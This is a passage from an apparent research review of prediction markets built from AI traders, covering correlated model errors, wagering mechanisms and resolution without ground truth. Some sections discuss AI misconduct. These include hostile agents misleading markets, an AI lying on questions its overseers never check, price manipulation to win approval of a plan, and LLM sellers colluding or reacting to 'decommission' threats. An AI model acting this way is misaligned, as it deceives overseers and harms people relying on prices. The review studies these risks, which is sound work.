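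They warn that markets of language models will become more uniform as developers align the models better. Preference training may still be a good choice for a market, because the larger Tulu model gained ten points of accuracy from it, and a crowd of weaker, less correlated copies might not make up that difference. The experiment compared correlations at each training stage but didn't test markets built from those models.

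Mixing models from different developers reduced the correlation most. Across Llama, Qwen2.5, Mistral and GLM-4, it averaged 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. Begin and colleagues calculate that this makes ten agents worth about 2.2 independent ones, but they treat every pair of agents as different models. In a market of five Llama and five Qwen agents, 20 of the 45 pairs are copies of the same model. With the published averages, the correlation in that market would be about 0.49, and its ten agents would be worth about 1.9 independent ones. Models from different developers can also agree more than these did, as the three in Kota's test did.

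Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2% with roles and 70.4% without, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Hostile traders

Some agents in a real market may want the price to be wrong. Begin and colleagues told some agents to work out the true answer and bet against it. They also ran the same mix of honest and hostile agents through a simple form of debate, in which every agent answers, reads the others' answers and reasoning, and answers again.

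| Honest and hostile agents | Single honest agent | Market | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 70.2% | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 and 5 | 70.2% | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 and 8 | 70.2% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 and 9 | 70.2% | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate did better than the market with an honest majority and much worse when nine of ten agents were hostile. With eight hostile agents, the margins of error overlap. Begin and colleagues attribute debate's collapse to misleading arguments that spread faster than honest agents can correct them. Traders in the market can't argue, and each further push on an LMSR price costs them more.

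Another probable reason the market resisted the hostile agents is that they were poor attackers. If they had simply reversed the answers that honest copies give, the correlation between the two groups' errors would have been about −0.70. It was −0.33, so the hostile agents often bet on the right answer, either because they misjudged the truth or because they didn't follow the instruction. Even so, a single honest agent was more accurate than the market in every row, so a user with a trustworthy agent would do better to ask it directly.

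In another test, hostile agents skipped a bet whenever the price of the true answer was above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.65, accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.2% with eight hostile agents, and from 58.4% to 75.2% with nine. Begin and colleagues describe this as attackers deterring themselves, because overturning a confident price is expensive. However, the program, rather than the agents, decided when to skip a bet, and it used the answer key to do so. Hostile trading therefore stopped exactly when the price was right, which probably explains how a market with eight hostile agents beat every honest market in the study. An attacker willing to lose money to mislead the market's users would have no reason to follow this rule.

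Begin and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The models were small, with at most 70 billion parameters, and the questions had only two answers. TruthfulQA's focus on common misconceptions could make the models' errors more alike than they would be on other questions. The betting rule is a rough guide that doesn't maximise profit. It also relies on stated confidence, and the agents reported 0.9 to 1.0 whether or not they were usually right.

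### Paying models to bet only when they know more

If stated confidence is unreliable, a market needs some other way to decide how much influence each model has. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, propose a mechanism in which each model reports a probability and a stake once, with no further trading. The combined forecast is the average of the probabilities, weighted by the stakes. When the question resolves, model $i$ receives

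$$\pi_i = w_i\,\big(s_i - b_{-i} - c\,w_i\big),$$

where $w_i$ is its stake, $s_i$ is the score of its forecast under a proper scoring rule, $b_{-i}$ is a benchmark score computed from the other models' reports, and $c$ is a constant that makes large stakes expensive.

A model can't change the benchmark, so whatever it stakes, it does best by reporting the probability it believes. Its most profitable stake is its expected lead over the benchmark divided by $2c$, or zero if it expects no lead. Suppose $c$ is 0.5, a forecast scores 1 minus the squared error, and the other models all report 0.5, which earns them 0.75 whatever happens. A model that believes the probability is 0.8 expects to score 0.84, a lead of 0.09, so it should stake 0.09, which earns about 0.004 on average. If it staked 0.18, it would expect to earn nothing. In the older mechanism that Luo and colleagues build on, the best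 stake is either nothing or as much as the rules allow, so it reveals little about how much better a model expects to be.

The sponsor may have to add money, but never more than a fixed amount per question (0.5 with the constants above), however many models take part. The benchmark is harder to define. In one variant, it is the average of the other models' scores. If two other models report 0.8 and 0.2 with equal stakes, their scores average 0.66 whatever the outcome, while a report of 0.5 always scores 0.75. A model that knows nothing about the question can therefore make a guaranteed profit by reporting the midpoint with a small stake. A second variant uses the score of the others' average forecast, which removes this profit, but a model can then sometimes gain when a rival's forecast improves.

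Luo and colleagues tested the mechanism with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They left the models unchanged and, for each one, used past payouts to train a small network that sets the stake based on the model's internal state. The table compares the first variant's accuracy with that of equal weighting, a central method with access to every model's internal state, and the best single model.

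| Questions and participants | Equal weights | Stakes | Central method | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research; four copies, one given the relevant abstract | 71.7% | 87.0% | 87.8% | 87.6% |
| Medical exams; four different models | 76.5% | 81.2% | 82.7% | 79.8% |
| General knowledge; four different models | 85.2% | 86.8% | 87.1% | 87.2% |
| School science; four different models | 87.4% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

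Weighting the models by their learned stakes clearly beat equal weighting and came close to the central method. It beat the best single model only on the medical exams, so most of the benefit came from identifying which model to rely on. Another test used forecasting questions on which evidence makes a well-informed model less certain. Weighting the models by their confidence gave worse forecasts than equal weighting on these questions, because the uninformed models were more confident. The learned stakes ranked the informed model first on every question.

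Stakes also partly limit the influence of duplicates. Suppose ten copies of one model face a single different model, and each side expects to outscore the other by 0.09. Each copy competes mostly against the other copies, which it can't outscore, so by the formula it stakes only about 0.025. The ten copies then have 74% of the total weight, compared with 91% under equal weights and 50% if there were only one copy.

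This design doesn't let the models learn from one another. In Galanis's easiest version, each agent would report 0.75, so any weighted average of the reports is also 0.75, while a market of competent traders reaches 1. In the hardest version, every agent would report 0.5. The mechanism suits models that differ in skill, or cases where one model has the decisive document, but it can't combine pieces of the answer that different models hold.

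### AI forecasters in live markets and tournaments

AI systems have improved quickly at answering real forecasting questions during 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, announced that its professional forecasters were still ahead of the AI systems it tested. It projected that AI would pass the wider Metaculus community by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027.

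Early results with real money were poor. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), language models traded their own accounts between 9 February and 9 March, losing an average of 22.6% on Kalshi but only 1.1% on Polymarket. On Polymarket, the models chose from all the markets on the exchange, which may have let them avoid questions they knew little about. One month is too short to separate skill from luck on either exchange.

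By July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute put the best AI systems level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on its benchmark ForecastBench. Level here means statistically indistinguishable, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen. The post compares recent tournament results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests. In September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

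Some of these systems also make money. Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio, and that a developer at Preseen had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The second result requires multiplying the money almost fivefold every month, which takes large bets relative to the account. People who bet like that and lose don't make the news. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports similar claims from founders and notes that one founder's claim to have beaten the stock market could be luck.

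The success so far has been on plain questions about whether something will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The experts it consulted thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on these questions.

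All of these systems traded against people or competed with them on questions that real events would settle. A good record there shows that an AI system can find errors in prices that people set, but not what happens when AI systems set the prices themselves, which may happen soon. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky expects AI forecasters to dominate Kalshi and Polymarket. The leading systems mostly build on language models from a few companies, so their errors could overlap as Begin and colleagues' copies did. Some developers already work against this overlap, intentionally or not, by combining models from several companies or, like the British company Mantic, by giving their system paywalled data that rival models can't easily get.

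## What settles the bets when the true answer cannot be observed?

The AI forecasters that now rival people have shown their skill on questions that later events settle. Many of the questions people most want to ask a capable system have no such event, such as whether a policy caused a fall in crime, whether a safety argument is sound, or what a plan will do to the world in a century. The problem grows as systems become more capable, because an answer is most valuable when nobody else could have worked it out, and such an answer is hard for anyone else to check.

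*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 ways of paying people for answers that nobody can verify, and describes several reasons why verification fails. A patient in a drug trial may be the only person who knows whether she drank alcohol. A policy-maker never sees what a rejected policy would have done. The outcome of a long-range forecast may be known only after the forecaster and her client have died. Some outcomes also make the payment worthless, so an adviser who will be paid next quarter only if the firm survives does best by reporting a zero chance of bankruptcy.

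Market making settles bets by H's final answer, and logical induction settles them once proofs are found. Other designs take the outcome from later traders, submitted evidence, AI judges, or a game between the two sides of the bet.

### Paying for agreement

The simplest substitute for an observed answer is to pay a respondent when her answer matches somebody else's. In Lehmann's example, a respondent who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture, but doubts that others will, earns more by writing "lynx". She is guessing what most people will say, so the payment discourages her from sharing private knowledge. Language models that share a popular misconception would agree on it and collect the full reward.

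A sponsor who can check some answers can do better by choosing which to check at random and paying based on those. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when applied only occasionally, because multiplying every payment by the same probability doesn't change which report is best. To find out which of ten studies would replicate, a sponsor could ask about all ten and repeat one chosen at random.

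If the sponsor checks only some questions, he has to raise the stakes to keep the same incentive. The trader in the first LMSR example, who gave a claim a probability of 0.8, expected to earn 19.3. If the sponsor checks one question in fifty, she expects only 0.39. Raising $b$ to 5,000 restores her incentive, but the sponsor can then lose up to 3,466 on a question that he does check. This method ties payment to the truth, but it covers only questions that somebody could check. An AI system that could tell which questions its overseers would never check could lie about those and answer the rest honestly.

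### Letting the last forecast decide

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) settles bets using a later agent's forecast instead of the event's outcome. Agents arrive one at a time. Each has a private clue, sees all the earlier forecasts and reports a probability once. After each report, the market has a fixed probability α of ending. The last $k$ agents receive a flat fee, and the others are paid according to the forecast of the final agent, called the reference agent.

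An agent who moves the forecast from $q_{t-1}$ to $q_t$ receives

$$b\left(r\log\frac{q_t}{q_{t-1}} + (1-r)\log\frac{1-q_t}{1-q_{t-1}}\right),$$

where $r$ is the reference agent's probability of "yes". This is the LMSR with one change: each "yes" contract pays $r$ dollars instead of $1 or nothing.

Suppose $b$ is 100 and an agent moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7, which is equivalent to buying 84.7 "yes" contracts for 51.1. If the reference agent reports 0.9, the contracts pay 0.90 each, or 76.3 in total, and the agent gains 25.2. If the reference agent reports 0.4, the contracts pay 33.9 and the agent loses 17.2. In an ordinary market, the same trade would gain 33.6 if the true answer were yes and lose 51.1 if it were no.

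An agent therefore does best to report what it expects the reference agent to report. If every agent is honest, this expectation equals the agent's own belief, because an agent that expected better-informed agents to give higher estimates on average should already have raised its own. The reference agent has seen everything the earlier agents reported and more, so its forecast can be used in place of the true answer.

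An agent can gain by misreporting because its report can influence the forecast that determines its payment. Srinivasan and colleagues give the example of a market at 0.5 in which the first agent's clue makes the probability either 0.49 or 0.99. The agent receives the clue for 0.49. The next agent's clue barely changes the forecast. If the first agent reports 0.49, it earns almost nothing. If it reports 0.99, the next agent believes it and also reports about 0.99, and the first agent earns about 64 with $b = 100$.

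The lie works because the reference agent has little other information. Suppose instead that each later agent has a clue that is right 70% of the time, and that these clues are independent given the true answer. The table shows what the first agent can expect from the false report, compared with about 0.02 for an honest one.

| Later clues behind the final forecast | Expected payment for falsely reporting 0.99 |
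|---|---|
| 1 | 62 |
| 5 | 39 |
| 8 | 6 |
| 9 | −5 |

With nine later clues, the evidence moves the final forecast away from 0.99 often enough that lying loses money. The sponsor can therefore remove the incentive to lie by making $k$ large enough. Srinivasan and colleagues' general formula for $k$ is much more conservative because it has to cover every market price, and it gives 234 for this example.

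Because the market ends at random after a report, no agent knows that it is the last, so each has to allow for the possibility that later agents will determine its payment. To score an average of $T$ agents, the sponsor sets α to $1/(T+k)$. If $T$ is 20 and $k$ is 9, the market has a 1 in 29 chance of ending after each report, and each agent has a 27% chance of receiving only the flat fee.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium: an agent who expects all the others to be honest would lose by lying. The proof needs five assumptions:

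- The agents are risk-neutral, reason perfectly by Bayes' rule and know this about each other.
- They agree in advance on how the clues relate to the answer.
- Different clues lead to different beliefs, so a forecast reveals the clue behind it.
- The clues are independent once the true answer is given, like several noisy readings of one quantity.
- Every clue carries at least some minimum of information, and no clue is overwhelmingly strong.

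All but the last of these assumptions are standard in the theory of ordinary prediction markets, but they exclude many realistic cases. For example, Galanis's agents held separate pieces of a puzzle, which breaks the fourth assumption, and they often failed to draw the inferences that the first assumption requires.

### Agreement without information

Hossain and colleagues designed their market partly to move resolution away from what they call "self-referential beliefs". An ordinary market pays traders according to the event, so a trader who knows that the crowd is wrong can bet against it and wait for the outcome. A self-resolving market pays them according to the crowd's last forecast instead. Suppose the price is 0.9, everyone expects the final forecast to be 0.9, and one trader knows that the claim is false. By moving the price to 0.1, she would earn 220 in an ordinary market with $b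 = 100$. In a self-resolving market, she would lose 176 if later agents ignored her and returned the price to 0.9.

If all agents expect the others to report 0.9 regardless of their clues, each does best to report 0.9 too. Srinivasan and colleagues call this an uninformative equilibrium and admit that their design can't remove it. They defend the design by arguing that agents earn nothing in this equilibrium, because an agent who repeats the previous forecast hasn't moved it, whereas honest agents can expect to earn something.

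Their proof contains an exception to this defence. The first agent is paid for moving the market from its opening price, so if all agents report 0.99, the first earns 64 and the rest earn nothing. If they report honestly and the evidence leads to a final forecast of 0.8, the scored agents together earn at most 19.3. An agent that doesn't know its position in the order therefore expects to earn more if everyone reports 0.99 regardless of the evidence than if everyone is honest, unless the evidence would lead to near certainty.

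Copies of one model seem especially likely to reach such an equilibrium because each can predict the others, without communicating, by considering what it would do itself. Training them on these payments could also favour the confident answer that pays the group most.

Even honest copies would violate the independence assumption, because their errors are correlated. At the error correlation of 0.70 that Begin and colleagues measured, nine copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. In the table above, the lie is unprofitable with nine independent clues but earns 62 with one.

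The design has another equilibrium in which all agents swap the meanings of "yes" and "no". Srinivasan and colleagues think agents are exceedingly unlikely to coordinate on it. This assumption is reasonable for people who understand the question, but less so for agents that learn only from rewards. In the greedy doctor experiment, half of the trained doctors learned to report the opposite of what they saw.

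A sponsor can guard against all of these equilibria by placing $k$ trusted agents at the end of the market. Srinivasan and colleagues mention this option because the other agents' honesty then follows by reasoning backwards from the end. The outcome depends on the trusted agents' clues and honesty, so the market can't settle a question they know nothing about.

Srinivasan and colleagues offer a proof and call for experiments. The closest evidence in Lehmann's review is a trial by Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 people each answered ten forecasting questions. Some received no reward for accuracy, some were scored against the real outcomes, and some against the predictions of a team of superforecasters. People paid for matching the superforecasters gave significantly more accurate answers than those who received no reward. But the superforecasters were themselves paid according to what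 really happened, so these payments still depended indirectly on real outcomes. Lehmann judges the evidence for most such schemes sparse and weak, partly because respondents rarely understand how the schemes work, and doesn't yet recommend using them.

### Letting submitted evidence decide

Hossain and colleagues' evidence market pays traders for evidence as well as forecasts, and can use that evidence to settle the question. Their main example is a market on which of several language models is best at a task. A piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, and it supports every model that answers correctly. Once the market has collected a set number of pieces, $K$, it draws the winner at random, with better odds for models supported by a larger share of the evidence.

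A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how much the evidence affects the draw. With two models, the odds of model A against model B are $e^{(\theta_A - \theta_B)/\tau}$, where θ is each model's share of support. Suppose A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and B answers 60. A wins with probability 0.88 at a temperature of 0.1, but only 0.52 at a temperature of 2.

The draw has to be random because traders can influence the outcome by withholding evidence. For example, a trader who has bet on B might submit only the questions that A gets wrong. Hossain and colleagues prove that withholding changes her probabilities for the outcome by at most $M/(\tau K)$ in total, where $M$ is the number of pieces she holds. If she holds 10 of the 100 pieces and the sponsor wants to limit this change to 0.05, the temperature has to be at least 2. A would then win only 62% of the time, even if it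 answered every question correctly and B answered none correctly. If the market collected 10,000 pieces, the temperature could be as low as 0.02, and a lead of 20 percentage points would make A virtually certain to win. The market can therefore reliably pick the model with the higher score only when no trader holds a large part of the evidence.

Hossain and colleagues reply that the sponsor can ignore the draw and choose the model with the most support once the evidence is in. But the market price still measures the traders' beliefs about the draw. At a temperature of 2, the price of A would stay near 0.52 even if every trader knew that A was better.

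The market pays for evidence by lowering $b$ as evidence accumulates. Suppose the price is 0.5, and a trader submits questions good enough to lower $b$ from 100 to 90 without changing the forecast. She receives $90 \log 0.5 - 100 \log 0.5 = 6.9$, whichever model wins. The expected payment is largest when the forecast is most uncertain, and at a price of 0.9 it would be 3.3. The sponsor's maximum loss is still no higher than if $b$ had stayed at its opening value.

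With these payments, a trader whose evidence can't affect the outcome does best to submit all of it and report her true belief. For the case where the evidence decides the outcome, Hossain and colleagues prove approximate honesty, meaning that at a high enough temperature a trader can gain no more than a chosen small amount by holding evidence back. The temperature needed rises with the stakes and with the trader's share of the evidence.

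These guarantees cover withholding real evidence but not inventing it. A payment that carries no risk would attract fake questions, so the market needs somebody to check submissions. Other traders would be poor judges because they would want to approve whatever supports their own bets. Hossain and colleagues instead use a language model, which accepts or rejects each piece and explains its decision. Anyone who disagrees can then bid for the right to challenge the decision by putting up money and writing a counter-argument. The same model reviews the whole exchange and decides again. If it reverses its decision, the challenger gets the money back with a small reward. Otherwise, the challenger loses the money.

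The challenge gives the model information it lacked, but a trader who is right still has to convince the model that made the mistake. Hossain and colleagues concede that the model remains a "centralized point of failure", but expect the problem to shrink as models improve.

The formula for scoring a question's quality makes the market rely more on the checking model. The score is the number of models that fail the question divided by the number that pass, so a question that one of five models passes scores 4, and one that four pass scores 0.25. A question with a wrong answer in its key can score as high as an excellent one, because the four models that answer correctly fail it and the one that makes the same error as the key passes. The market relies on the checking model to detect the wrong key, and nothing else in the market would correct it if the question is too hard for that model.

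### AI systems as resolvers

Kota tested how well language models can declare outcomes directly, using 1,189 Kalshi questions. For each question, a search engine retrieved up to ten sources published no later than a day after the question resolved. GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B received the same sources. In one arrangement, they answered separately and voted, with votes weighted by confidence. In the other, each model could revise its answer after reading the others' answers and reasoning.

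Discussion was right on about 76% of questions, compared with 83.4% for voting, and did worse than every model working alone. Kota attributes this to confidently wrong models persuading the others to abandon correct answers. In Begin and colleagues' tests, discussion helped when most agents were honest, but here it lowered accuracy even though nobody had told any model to mislead.

Accuracy also varied by subject, and was above 92% on sports and financial questions but below 67% on questions about cryptocurrency and companies, whichever method Kota used. For about 14% of all questions, no combination of models gave the right answer. Earlier single-model systems had similar weaknesses. Kota reports that one from Chainlink Labs, which supplies data to blockchains, was right on 99.7% of sports questions but only 84–85% of questions on politics and cryptocurrency.

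These errors would affect prices before any contract is resolved, because traders bet on the resolver's verdict. If a resolver is right two times out of three and nobody can predict its mistakes, a contract on a claim that everyone knows is true should trade at about 67 cents.

Kota's remedy is to let the models settle only the questions on which they all agree with high confidence, and to send the rest to people. The models agreed this way on about 560 questions, 47% of the total, and were right on 97.9% of them, which still leaves about a dozen wrong verdicts. On the other questions, the weighted vote was right only about 71% of the time.

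Kalshi had already settled every question in the test, so the experiment measures how well models read public records of events. It doesn't show how they would judge a question with no such record. Agreement between the models was a useful sign of accuracy here, but Kota could establish that only because he had the answers. On questions whose answers can't be observed, a sponsor couldn't tell how often the models agreed on a wrong answer, and the correlations between the three models' errors suggest they would do so regularly.

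### Betting on claims that no finite evidence settles

Some claims can't be settled by any amount of evidence. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) starts with two easier cases. "Bob will die" is verifiable because, if it is true, people will eventually see him die, so an ordinary contract can pay $1 when that happens. "Bob is immortal" is falsifiable, so its contract can pay $1 immediately and require the holder to return the money if Bob dies.

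Neither contract works for the claim "after some date, this river will never flood again". A flood next year doesn't refute it, because that flood could be the last, and a century without floods doesn't prove it.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show why settling such a claim on the evidence so far, and updating the payment as more arrives, fails. Their example is the false claim that some number is at least as large as every number. Among the numbers up to 10, 10 satisfies the claim, and among the numbers up to a million, a million does. A contract based only on the numbers checked so far would therefore always treat the claim as true.

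They propose a game in its place, adapted from the logician Jaakko Hintikka. One player, the Verifier, wins $1 if the claim survives, and the other, the Falsifier, wins $1 if it doesn't. The Verifier chooses examples wherever the claim says "some", and the Falsifier chooses wherever it says "every". Each choice has to be a finite list. For the river, the game could go as follows:

1. The Verifier names a date, such as 1 January 2040.
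2. The Falsifier names a finite list of later dates, such as every day from 2040 to 2060.
3. If the river floods on any of those days, the Falsifier wins. If it doesn't, the Verifier wins once the last day has passed.

The price of the claim is what traders will pay to play as the Verifier. In the example with numbers, the Verifier might name 1,000, and the Falsifier would answer 1,001. The Falsifier can always name a larger number, so nobody should pay to play as the Verifier, and the price of the false claim is zero.

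The game depends on truth because every play ends in a fact that people can check. Debate works similarly when it narrows a dispute over a long sum to a single number. Logical induction also prices sentences that no proof will ever settle, but no bet on them pays out, so those prices are never tested.

The price doesn't always equal a trader's probability that the claim is true. Suppose the river's last flood will come in 2300, so the claim is true. A Verifier who names 2040 still loses to a Falsifier who lists every day of the next three centuries. A Verifier who names 2500 would win, but only after 2500. The price also reflects whether a player can find a winning example and how long the players are willing to wait. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh relate this to constructivism, the view in the philosophy of mathematics that showing something exists means being able to produce it.

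They also prove that no design can avoid such compromises altogether. For claims in which "some" and "every" alternate four or more times, no single computer program can calculate payments that approach $1 for every true claim and zero for every false one. The same holds for a logarithmic score.

The game helps only with claims that can be reduced to something observable. The players cannot reduce "The treaty was fair" this way because it contains no "some" or "every" to replace with examples until a checkable fact remains. The market would still need a judge to settle a bet on that claim.

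## Can AI traders profit by colluding, moving the price or changing the outcome?

Every market design relies on traders who want to win and are worse off when they lose. AI traders own nothing, so the market's designer has to supply a substitute for money. That substitute affects whether the traders compete, whether anyone corrects a false price, and whether a forecaster gains more by changing an event than by predicting it.

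### What stands in for money

The usual substitutes are a training reward, a budget stated in a prompt, and somebody else's real funds.

When profit is the training reward, training makes a trader's losing strategies less likely. Losses therefore have a lasting effect, but the trader stays in the market as a changed model. Rewarding profit also trains traders in more than accuracy. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that profit depends on the size and timing of bets and the trader's appetite for risk as well as forecasting skill, so it evaluates its AI forecasters by their Brier scores.

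A budget in a prompt has no effect after the session ends. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) gave ten GPT-5.2 agents $10,000 each and told them to maximise their final wealth. In pilot runs, agents told to avoid risk hardly traded, and the experimenter dropped them. The agents' motive came from the wording of the prompt, as it did when Begin and colleagues made honest traders hostile by changing their instructions.

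When an AI agent trades real money, the money belongs to a customer. Galanis notes that Robinhood, a large American trading platform, announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts. A customer who loses money may disconnect the agent, but the same model goes on trading for other customers.

Losses improve later prices only if they reduce the influence of bad traders. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes markets on whether scientific findings will replicate, in which people receive $25 for each market and can't carry money between markets. A person who loses everything on one study still has $25 to bet on the next, so traders' wealth doesn't reflect their accuracy in earlier markets. Removing a losing copy of a model also achieves little, because the remaining copies make similar mistakes.

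Copies of a model may also fail to compete with each other. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), GPT-4 ran five firms that each chose how much to produce. The copies chose different quantities, but the leading firms held back output, which raised the price for all five. Every firm earned at least the competitive profit, and the smallest firm earned more than twice that.

### Informed traders who hold back

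Traders in a market meant to gather information can collude by betting less than their information justifies, much as a cartel holds back output. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) use a standard model by the economist Albert Kyle to show why this can be profitable. Two traders learn the true value of an asset. Other people place random orders, and a market maker who sees only the total raises the price in proportion to it. Large orders therefore make the price worse for the traders who place them.

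Suppose the asset is worth 1 more than the market expected, and each unit ordered raises the price by 0.47. The random orders average zero.

| Ada's order | Ben's order | Average rise in price | Ada's profit | Ben's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The first row is the competitive equilibrium. In the second, both traders hold back and earn an eighth more, and the price reflects only half of what they know instead of two thirds. Such a cartel is fragile because, as the third row shows, Ada earns more by cheating while Ben holds back. It lasts only if he would punish her or if neither discovers that cheating is more profitable.

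Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found both kinds of collusion in simulations. They placed two informed speculators, who couldn't communicate, in an extended version of Kyle's market model. Each speculator used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the payoff of each action and gradually stops experimenting. The researchers ran each setting 1,000 times, ending each run only when neither strategy had changed for a million periods. At every level of random trading they tested, the speculators' average profits were between the competitive and cartel levels.

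When there was little random trading and many investors ignored information about the asset's value, the speculators learned to punish cheating. If the price moved more than it would have under their usual restraint, they traded aggressively for a while, and everyone's profits fell. With more random trading, the speculators could no longer tell from prices who had cheated, and this kind of collusion disappeared.

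Profits then rose again for another reason. A large order does badly when random orders happen to push the price the same way. The algorithm then lowers its estimate of that order's profit and stops using it, so it gets no further results that could correct the estimate. When an order does well by luck, the algorithm keeps using it, and later results correct the estimate. Over time, both speculators abandon large orders that would have been profitable. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

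Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues say there was no "agreement, communication, or intent". This matters for the law, but people who rely on the price lose information whether or not the traders had an agreement. The remedy does depend on whether the cause is punishment of cheating or bad learning. If nobody punishes cheating, a newcomer who trades on the full information will profit and correct the price.

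### Would language models punish a cheat?

To test whether AI traders punish cheating, Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to cheat for one period, and compared its rival's behavior in the two versions. Their Q-learning traders cut their trading by 86% of the difference between the competitive and cartel levels, but the rival never reacted to cheating. The cheating trader gained 23% of one period's competitive profit. A learner that valued only current-period profit, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, traded even less.

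They also trained small language models with their trading profits as the reward. Qwen3-0.6B, trained against copies of itself, learned to order exactly the value stated in its prompt. In a market with twice the usual random trading, this earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, about as much as a cartel would earn. But the model placed the same orders when it traded alone, so it had learned a fixed habit that happened to suit that market.

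In a second game, two firms set prices, and the model's behavior depended on its training partner. After training against copies of itself, the model charged close to the competitive price and ignored its rival. After training against a rival that copied its last price, it kept prices at the monopoly level and never punished price cuts. After training against a rival that undercut it, it learned to match the cuts. When paired with a copy of itself, each of the last two models earned the same near-cartel profits, but only the one trained against an undercutter punished price cuts. The model learned to do this in four of nine training runs, and in tests a 5% price cut was still profitable for the rival, while a 20% cut was not. Tran and Yu also tested models that were prompted but not trained on the game, and only one of nine punished a rival for cheating.

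These results limit what we can infer from high profits. The Cournot experiment treats its firms' profits as evidence of intentional collusion, but it didn't force any firm to cheat. Profits may also be high because language models trade badly. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of language models approach the competitive price less reliably than markets of people.

Communication and pressure make coordination more likely. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) ran 30-round market sessions with five sellers, who valued one lot of metal at $80, and five buyers, who valued it at $100. The competitive price was $90. GPT-4.1 played the sellers in the conditions below.

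| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers can't send messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Sellers can send messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages, with a warning that a regulator reads them | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with a threat from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | $450 |

The threat was only text in the prompt, stating that management tracked the average price of each seller's closed trades and would "decommission" sellers with poor margins. The sellers responded to this measure by holding out for high prices, and probably lost trades by doing so, since their profits didn't rise. The warning about a regulator lowered prices, but not when the sellers had also received the threat.

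Mixing models may not prevent collusion. Mixed groups of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers traded at an average price of $89.37, compared with $91.44 for GPT-4.1 alone, but the error ranges overlap. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also describes evidence that mixing models doesn't reliably disrupt collusion, and that being alike doesn't make two copies of one model collude more strongly.

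### Market rules that make collusion pay

Traders can collude by punishing cheats only if the same traders meet repeatedly, care about later profits, and see prices clear enough to reveal cheating. In Dou and colleagues' model, this kind of collusion is impossible when the market maker cares mainly about setting an accurate price. Collusion through bad learning does not require any of these conditions, and they prove that it can exist at any level of random trading. More speculators weaken both kinds of collusion.

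Speculators can collude more easily when they use the same algorithm, though Dou and colleagues don't consider this necessary. They argue that speculators would avoid upgrading their algorithms, because rivals would upgrade too and everyone's profits would shrink. That reasoning applies to a speculator already earning cartel profits, but not to a newcomer, who has none to protect.

The LMSR removes much of the incentive to hold back information, because the traders' combined payment doesn't depend on the path the price takes. If every trader is informed, the group maximizes its expected payment by moving the price to the probability its combined information supports, so a perfect cartel would put everything it knows into the price. When uninformed traders take part, though, informed traders can earn more by letting them push the price further from the truth before correcting it. Collusion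 also pays when the traders' own reports decide the payout, as in the self-resolving market, where a group can profit by agreeing on 0.99 regardless of the evidence.

### Paying to move the price

Some traders may accept a loss to make other people believe a false price. A company might want its product to look likely to succeed, or an AI system might want its overseers to approve a plan.

Hanson has long argued that manipulators can make a market more accurate. In his post *Rah Price Manipulators*, he counts them among the uninformed traders, whose losses reward those who know more. Suppose an LMSR market with $b = 100$ is correctly priced at 0.5. A manipulator who pushes the price to 0.7 pays 51.1 for contracts worth 42.4 on average, an expected loss of 8.7. A trader who knows that 0.5 is right can push the price back and expect to gain that 8.7, but would have earned nothing without the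 manipulator. If researching the correct price costs 5, the manipulation therefore makes the research worthwhile.

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) analyzes price manipulation in a model based on Kyle's. If the other traders know how far a manipulator wants to push the price on average, they allow for it and the push has no effect. Greater uncertainty about the manipulator's target can raise average accuracy, because traders can then profit more from becoming informed.

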